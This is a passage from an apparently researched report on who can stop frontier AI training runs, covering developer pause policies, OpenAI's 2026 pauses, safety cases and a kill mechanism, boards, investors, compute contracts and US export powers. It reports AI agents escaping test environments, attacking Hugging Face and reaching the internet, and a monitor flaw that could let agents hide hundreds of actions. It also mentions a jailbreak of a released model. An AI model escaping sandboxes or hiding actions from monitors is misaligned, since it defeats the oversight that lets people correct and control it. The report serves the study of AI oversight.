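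In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepted that the competitive argument made sense on its own terms, but he objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate, and concluded that the company had abandoned the principle of not building what it could not confidently make safe. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the rewrite, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that originally.

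The condition about a substantial lead has a further weakness, which is that the promise would bind Anthropic only when a pause would do little harm to its competitive position. If three developers are within two months of each other, each finds that its newest model is unsafe, and all have promised to pause only when they are well ahead, none of them has to stop. Yet a pause by all three would leave their ranking unchanged. Stelling and colleagues warned about this in 2025, when they found that several companies measured their risks relative to their competitors' and that standards could therefore weaken across the industry.

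Anthropic has amended the policy three times since February (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy. Later that month it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of its directors. The trust can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These changes help the trustees learn of a dangerous run but do not authorise them to stop it. The May update mainly revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

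Kaplan's position also limits his independence as the officer. He is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Anthropic, so he helps lead the research whose risks he is responsible for. He has far more influence than a compliance officer hired from outside, but as part of top management he cannot easily serve as a check on it.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during its training. OpenAI paused work after both incidents. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

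| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Secured and tested its research environments and expanded monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | Ran smaller jobs to check models' behaviour and set new safety and security requirements |
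| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Let AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems |

The pauses in August had another cause besides the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face had made its new safeguards more urgent but had not directly prompted them, according to Fortune. OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

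OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job and decided which could resume. OpenAI moved safety research to more secure systems first, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still paused on 18 August because they had not yet been moved.

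OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from its policy staff, that it had not paused all research, training or products. In its main statement, it mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of "alignment", meaning that its models behave as intended, before it started its largest run. Ten days later the run was under way again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the new safety and security requirements were now in place, but not how much evidence of alignment the company had considered enough. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the same statement, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had therefore set the threshold, tested the model, and decided itself when the safeguards were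 good enough.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, according to its statement of 31 August. The pause came six months after it dropped its promise to pause, and fits its claim that it would still stop when it saw good reason.

OpenAI's September pause was wider than the one in August. It began after the incident on 20 September and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had its own AI agents attack the research systems, and some of the agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then repaired the flaws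 and cut its training systems off from the internet.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems for safety, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

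None of these pauses had a fixed end date with a vote or an outside review. By default, work stayed stopped until OpenAI was satisfied. That is cautious as long as the people who make that judgment are not under too much pressure to resume.

### Safety cases and a 35-second stop

On 28 September, while its most capable models were still paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers already use safety cases. OpenAI described full safety cases for AI training as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is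 hard to predict.

Stelling and colleagues explain that a safety case for an AI model can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI could not use the first argument for Astra's cyber skills because it had already rated them Critical. It would have to use one of the other two, which are harder to prove.

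A training run usually continues until somebody objects and wins the argument, but if the developer requires a safety case, the run has to wait until somebody approves the evidence. The approver can then hold up the run by doing nothing. How much this limits top management depends on who the approver is and whether an executive can replace or overrule that person.

By November OpenAI had built part of this into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room. When a researcher starts a job, the job requests an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. A monitoring system that detects a problem can send a termination request, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request for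 output is denied.

Every research job that uses AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case, though Raj does not report who approves the safety cases. OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so the documents are probably less rigorous than those used in aviation. Reinforcement learning constantly needs new output from the model, so cutting off that output stops the training. Control Room would presumably not stop a job that only trains a model on existing text, because that job does not need new output.

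In August, OpenAI also gave its staff a new instruction for when its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The monitors alert the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detection, so a suspicious job could run for about an hour before anyone had to stop it.

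For that first hour, relatively junior employees may have more power over a run than they had before 2026. They can stop it without first convincing an executive, and being unsure is reason enough. But the instruction covers only the initial stop, and OpenAI has not given these teams a right to keep the run stopped if an executive wants it to continue.

### Whether anyone overruled top management

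OpenAI did not name the person who ordered the August pauses, and wrote "we" throughout. It did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in either of its two main statements on the pauses.

The leadership appears to have agreed with the decision. On 28 July, three weeks before the announcement, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI might need to pace its development, according to Forkast. Under the company's framework, the leadership had the final decision in any case. In September OpenAI repeated that it would slow or stop development whenever it found an unacceptable risk, which again leaves the company to judge whether a risk is unacceptable.

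The internal checks may have had an effect even without a public dispute. The advisory group may have recommended the pauses to reluctant executives, or the committee may have pressed for them in private. The framework may also have made a difference, because OpenAI had committed in writing to safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and ignoring that commitment a few weeks after a widely reported attack would have been embarrassing and legally risky. The pressure that Karnofsky described did not stop OpenAI's assessors from rating Astra as possibly Critical, even though the rating would delay their own company's work.

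Executives who must follow a rule can often change it. Anthropic's leaders removed their promise to pause when they decided that it no longer served its purpose, and OpenAI has announced that it will revise the *Preparedness Framework*. Such a promise restrains top management only while breaking or rewriting it would hurt the company more than keeping it. A clear test of the internal checks would be a case in which someone else inside the company stopped a run that the chief executive wanted to continue. None of the 2026 pauses is known to be such a case.

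The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped their test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has investigated the incident openly. But the company has acknowledged that it did not monitor all of its training and research jobs that used tools at the time. Employees with the authority to stop a run may therefore not have known when an unmonitored job needed to be stopped.

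## Can boards, investors or suppliers refuse the money or the chips?

To train a larger model, a chief executive needs directors to accept the spending, investors or lenders to cover costs that revenue does not yet cover, and suppliers to deliver the chips. Any of them can refuse, but whether a refusal stops a training run depends on how soon it would affect the developer and whether someone else could provide the same money or chips.

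In American companies, the directors appoint the chief executive and oversee the business. They usually let executives sign contracts up to a certain value and approve larger ones themselves, such as a multi-year chip order. Frontier developers do not publish these limits. Shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, but they do not vote on chip orders, so shareholders who object to the spending have to elect different directors.

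### Who chooses the directors

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Position of other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the company's board and can remove its members | Microsoft and other investors own most of the shares but do not appoint directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority, and the seven founders control the vote on the rest | Public investors have one vote per share, and most strategic partners have none |
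| Google DeepMind | It belongs to Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes | They cannot outvote Page and Brin |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes | They cannot outvote Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | It belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes | They cannot outvote Musk |

Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the boards of companies they run. If a Meta director refused to approve a data centre, Zuckerberg could replace them with someone who would. Sundar Pichai is in a weaker position at Alphabet because Page and Brin hold the votes and could replace the directors who employ him.

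OpenAI's investors gave up control of the board. After the company reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it and the OpenAI Foundation about 26%, but the Foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Almost all of them also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation, so the power to remove OpenAI's directors lay largely with those directors themselves.

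Anthropic divides control of its board between its founders and the Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove most of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The founders decide the election of the remaining directors through their special share. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces parts of this design to those two men.

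The Trust cannot dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to find directors willing to dismiss him and replace any who were not. It has already appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic.

A vacancy can deprive the Trust of its majority on Anthropic's board. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was empty. The chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a large order for chips and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have approved it with his tie-breaking vote. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

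In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to judging the safety of AI.

Anthropic's directors have an unusual legal reason to turn down profitable spending. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. If shareholders complained that the board had refused to pay for a dangerous training run, the board could cite that duty. But the directors decide how to strike the balance, and they could also cite the mission to justify staying at the frontier.

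### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors learned in November 2023 that a legal power may give little control in practice. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and investors could not vote on its members. Microsoft had no board seat, although it had committed about $13 billion.

On 17 November, four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman. Their public statement accused him of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

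Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because a long dispute could have stopped a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days, Altman had agreed to return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

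The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed these events for OpenAI, found in 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors' main problem was that they could not make the staff stay after removing him. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and could have hired the same people to use that capacity at Microsoft.

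Another board might do better than OpenAI's, which gave staff almost no reasons for firing Sam Altman in 2023 and had not won over Microsoft beforehand. A board with published evidence that a model was dangerous might keep more support, and refusing one contract would provoke less resistance than firing a popular chief executive. But employees of frontier developers now hold far more valuable shares than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, so they have more to lose from a dispute. The firing also did not show whether directors could block a training budget, since the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour.

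### Money in instalments

Investors rarely hand over tens of billions of dollars at once. In a staged investment, they promise a total and release it in instalments, called tranches, on set dates or when the company meets a condition. If the company fails to meet the condition, the investor can withhold the rest without having to sue to recover what it has already paid.

OpenAI's largest investors have used several versions of this arrangement. The companies announced the following terms themselves.

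| Investor and date | Amount | Condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, March 2025 | Up to $40 billion, including money from co-investors | The total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI reorganised by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reorganised in October, and SoftBank completed its investment in December |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Nvidia would invest in steps as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into operation | In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment by Nvidia as part of a wider funding round |
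| Amazon, February 2026 | $50 billion | Amazon would invest $15 billion first and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions | With the same deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years |

SoftBank's condition also gave other parties leverage over OpenAI, which could not complete its reorganisation if Microsoft or the attorney general of Delaware or California objected. If any of them had kept objecting past December, OpenAI might have lost up to $20 billion, although none of them had promised it any of that money.

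Nvidia's plan was only a letter of intent, a statement of what two companies hope to agree on, so Nvidia could withdraw or change its offer without breaking a contract. Nvidia warned shareholders in November 2025 that it might never reach a final agreement.

Under that plan, OpenAI would have received more money the faster it installed Nvidia's chips. Amazon similarly agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, each tied to a target for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD also tie part of their funding for Anthropic to its leases or to the start-up of their equipment. A developer that chose to build more slowly under such terms would receive its money later or not at all. None of the published conditions requires a developer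 to show that its models are safe.

Amazon can refuse Anthropic new money, but it has little say over how Anthropic spends the money it already has. Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer seat. Alphabet's option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares also covers a class without general voting rights.

A refusal by one investor would also matter less now than a few years ago. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September 2026. It then raised about $81.3 billion in its initial public offering and began trading on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic told investors that the offering could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding sources.

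Lenders still need persuading, because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly but only for a short time. Google and Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, have longer records and steadier income. Epoch AI explains that their backing makes investors more willing to pay for hardware that Anthropic will lease for years. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

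If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. Suppose Anthropic still owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $5 billion. Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $2.75 billion. Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion after the equipment starts operating.

Broadcom was free to refuse this guarantee, and without it the lenders might have charged much more or declined. A credit analyst quoted by UA.News considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers use them. Broadcom gave up much of its influence over the deal by signing. It now has a financial reason to keep Anthropic in business, since it would owe the lenders money if Anthropic failed.

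### Exclusive suppliers and first refusals

A contract can give a supplier control over where a developer gets its compute. Under an exclusivity clause, the developer may buy only from that supplier unless the supplier agrees to an exception. A right of first refusal is weaker, requiring only that the developer give the supplier a chance to provide the same capacity before accepting another supplier's offer.

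In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, which in effect let Microsoft veto any expansion outside its own cloud. When OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Microsoft could supply, it had to ask for an exception, as in June 2024, when the companies arranged for OpenAI to use Oracle's data centres.

In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so it could no longer stop OpenAI from getting chips by declining to supply them. For example, if Oracle offered OpenAI 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, Microsoft could take the business by offering the capacity itself, but if it declined, OpenAI could sign with Oracle.

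In October 2025, Microsoft also gave up its right to control OpenAI's use of other suppliers, and in exchange OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Once a supplier has signed a contract, it can still suspend service temporarily or terminate the contract. Standard cloud terms generally allow suspension when a customer fails to pay, threatens the system's security or breaks the rules on acceptable use. Termination sometimes requires a serious breach that the customer has failed to correct, and sometimes requires only a period of notice. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and publish only summaries, so outsiders cannot tell how far the standard terms on suspension apply to them.

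Google had most of its power over Anthropic before it signed a contract to supply computing capacity. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Google could have kept those chips for its own laboratory, which competes with Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the parties to this contract, like those to Amazon's and Microsoft's, mostly cannot cancel unless one of them commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

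The table below shows Anthropic's main published commitments in November 2026. The Google, Microsoft and Lambda figures come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Published ways to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Mostly limited to a serious, uncorrected breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | A material breach by Amazon |
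| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, to 2033 | Mostly limited to a serious, uncorrected breach |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side after a fixed initial period |
| Lambda, a cloud company | $34.9 billion under one contract | Either side may cancel, because a deadline for leasing a site has passed |

A construction delay can create a right to refuse, as it did under Lambda's contract. Either side could now leave, or ask for better terms in return for staying. Neither had given notice by 10 November, and Anthropic said it did not currently intend to.

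### Whether SpaceX can take back Colossus

When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal in May 2026, Musk claimed on X that his company could "reclaim the compute" if Claude acted in ways that harmed humanity. Anthropic's announcement did not mention such a right, and it was unclear whether the contract included one, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026).

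Three weeks later, Musk gave a commercial reason for taking the capacity back, writing that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". He described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and promised Anthropic a reasonable transition, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

SpaceX's prospectus is better evidence than either post, because securities law makes the company answerable for what it tells investors. In the passage Willison reproduced, the 90-day exit does not depend on harm or scarcity. SpaceX also left out the six-month lease, as The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted.

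The contracts could answer this question, but SpaceX did not file them. Its lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a letter that it did not have to, partly because either side could leave after 90 days "without adverse contractual consequences". SpaceX also argued that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the letter and compares the two companies' filings.

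The filings confirm that SpaceX can take the capacity back for any reason after giving notice, but not that it has a special right to reclaim it if Claude harms humanity. If that right exists, it would matter most before SpaceX is allowed to give ordinary notice. Its effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as harm and how quickly SpaceX could act, neither of which Musk specified in his post.

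The companies have since enlarged the deal and lengthened the fixed period. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take back the first part of the capacity around April and the rest around June.

Losing SpaceX's compute would hurt Anthropic badly. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, so about half of that spending may have gone to SpaceX. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count the payments differently.

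SpaceX would also suffer, at least until it found other tenants. Gene Munster, an investor interviewed by Roytburg, put the chance that the deal would last two years at 80% and saw Musk's habit of changing his mind as the main risk. In November an unconfirmed note circulated on X that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

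Musk comes closer than any other supplier to holding a veto over part of Anthropic's compute. He can end the deal on three months' notice without proving a breach, and he has a use for the chips. Anthropic would have those three months to finish a training run or move it elsewhere.

### Paying for chips during a pause

Long contracts protect a developer from its suppliers, but they also reduce what it saves by stopping work. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it had used only $90 billion of services by then, it would still owe the other $20 billion.

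The size of Anthropic's commitments depends on what one counts. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). In November, Anthropic itself reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute and infrastructure, with some running to 2045 (*Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, Observer, 2026). An earlier version of that total left out another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts (*Anthropic’s S-1*, National Law Review).

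Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, an average of $5.9 billion a month. Some payments will come later if suppliers are late, because Anthropic pays the large cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

To see what a one-month pause might cost, suppose a developer of about this size owes $6 billion a month for compute and uses two-thirds of that compute, worth $4 billion, for training and research. It stops all training and research for a month but continues to serve customers, and 80% of the payments are due whether or not it uses the chips.

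| What the developer does with the research chips | Payments it avoids or recovers | Net cost of chips during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them idle and cancels what it can | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Also uses half of them for customers, at a price that just covers their cost | $2.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

The two-thirds in this example matches Tom's Hardware's estimate of the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. The 80% comes from Reuters' report on Anthropic's planned spending over a decade, so the share for a single month could be quite different. Anthropic might also make up some of the lost use later, since its minimum with Amazon covers ten years. The calculation leaves out the month's delay to the next model, which may be the largest loss.

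Pausing only the final training runs would cost much less. If those runs used about a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the pause would free compute worth about $0.4 billion a month, which researchers could use for other experiments.

Anthropic's contracts put it under pressure to keep earning revenue, which is a weaker claim than Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument that the money already committed will not let the companies slow down. Anthropic has to pay most of its suppliers whether it trains or pauses, so the payments themselves are no reason to prefer training. But it has to earn the money to make them. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and a full year at that rate would roughly equal the $70.7 billion due, before salaries and other costs. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions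 in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a model were late, Anthropic could lose some of them and still have to pay its suppliers.

This pressure is bearable during a short pause. Anthropic's cash and credit at the end of September would have covered about two years of payments at the average rate, even without any revenue. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that month despite its own large commitments.

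For a longer pause, the SpaceX contract would matter most, because Anthropic can leave it too. If the fixed periods had ended and Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would pay for three more months and save about $9.3 billion over the remaining three. But SpaceX could then use the chips to train Grok, and Anthropic would have to find replacements before it could resume at the same scale.

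## What can the US government withhold under existing law?

No federal statute expressly lets an official order a private developer to stop training a model. The government has older powers over exports, industrial production for national defence, foreign dealings during an emergency and its own purchases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict who could use two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide within hours. The order did not take any chips, money or electricity away from Anthropic's training.

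In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed the laws that might let the government license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. It concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation. An order to stop one training run is a smaller step, and an aggressive administration might try to stretch an existing statute to cover it.

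Congress has added little since then. By the end of July 2026, it had passed only one AI law in its current term, a ban on sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to the law firm Buchanan. A House bill introduced that month would give the Department of Homeland Security a new power to order shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In December the White House was still working out the details of a voluntary agreement with developers.

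| Existing power | Who holds it | Ground | Time limit | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security | National security or foreign policy | None for a licence requirement | A suit claiming that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution |
| Priorities and allocations under the Defense Production Act | The president, who has delegated them to six agencies | Promoting the national defence | None for a single order, but Congress must renew the act periodically | A suit claiming that the order goes beyond the act |
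| Emergency economic powers | The president, usually acting through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | One year, which the president can renew | A suit claiming that the order goes beyond the statute |
| Conditions on federal contracts | The agency that buys the service | The contract's terms or the law on government purchasing | The length of the contract or of the exclusion | A claim under the contract or a suit against the exclusion |

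### Export controls on chips and models

The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that sellers need a licence to export, in some cases only to certain countries. The list covers advanced AI chips bound for China. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign buyers, including the Chinese chip firm Cambricon, to whom sellers need a licence to export. CSET's *Don’t Forget the Catch-All Basics* describes Commerce's "catch-all" rules, which apply to otherwise unrestricted goods that could help with weapons programmes.

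These rules let the government withhold compute directly from developers abroad. They do little to an American developer that installs Nvidia's chips in Ohio, because it exports nothing. If that developer planned a data centre in a country where chip exports require a licence, Commerce could hold up the chips for that site.

A model can also be an export, because its weights, the numbers inside it, are enough to run a copy on someone else's chips. The Biden administration briefly put some model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

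Commerce can require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of export without first publishing a new rule. It does this by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter, and the requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers.

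### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying technology, but Fable has extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public. Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

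Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's contract largely prevented it from refusing Anthropic compute, but its report led the government to take two models off the market.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Just Security could not tell why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected a campaign against it. Commerce's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders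 had no good way to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

About a week before the end of June, Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, work with officials on the security of future models and report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

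The order had no published end date, and Anthropic had to keep the models closed to foreigners unless Commerce decided otherwise. No legislature had a vote at any stage.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the legal theory was plausible but uncertain, because much depends on what Commerce was controlling.

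Weights are the easiest to classify, since they are the technology itself. But a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer rather than the weights, and answers are harder to classify. Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. Most answers contain no such information, so to block them all, Commerce would have to argue that there is no other way to keep the dangerous ones from foreigners.

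The government's legal case is weakest for withholding access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on deemed exports, which applies only if the company "releases" technology to a foreigner. Commerce wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rules exclude finished programs.

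Commerce also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, to justify an order that covered foreigners of every nationality. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access from abroad. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such access. These points make an order about weights much easier to defend than an order about ordinary customers.

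Companies can challenge an export order in court only on narrow grounds. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the statute normally used to sue federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute could support the order, according to the national-security site War on the Rocks. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to decide. Judges often dismiss a case once the government withdraws the order, although Legion could point out that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose it.

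### What the order left running

Commerce did not tell Anthropic to stop a training job or give up any chips. Anthropic could in principle have moved the chips that served Fable's users to other models or to research. The lost use could still have hurt later training by reducing revenue, but 18 days of lost revenue was small compared with Anthropic's available cash and credit.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that a power to switch models off is fully effective only for models run this way. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can keep using them, and export rules generally do not cover software freely available to the public.

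An order limited to weights could come closer to slowing a run. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a licence requirement could bar those without permanent residence from handling the weights of a model in training. Rozenshtein worried that such an order would exclude some of the people needed to fix the security problem. Managers would have to reassign work to other staff or wait for licences. That would delay the run, although Commerce would be restricting who could work on it and the developer would keep its chips.

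### Priorities and allocations

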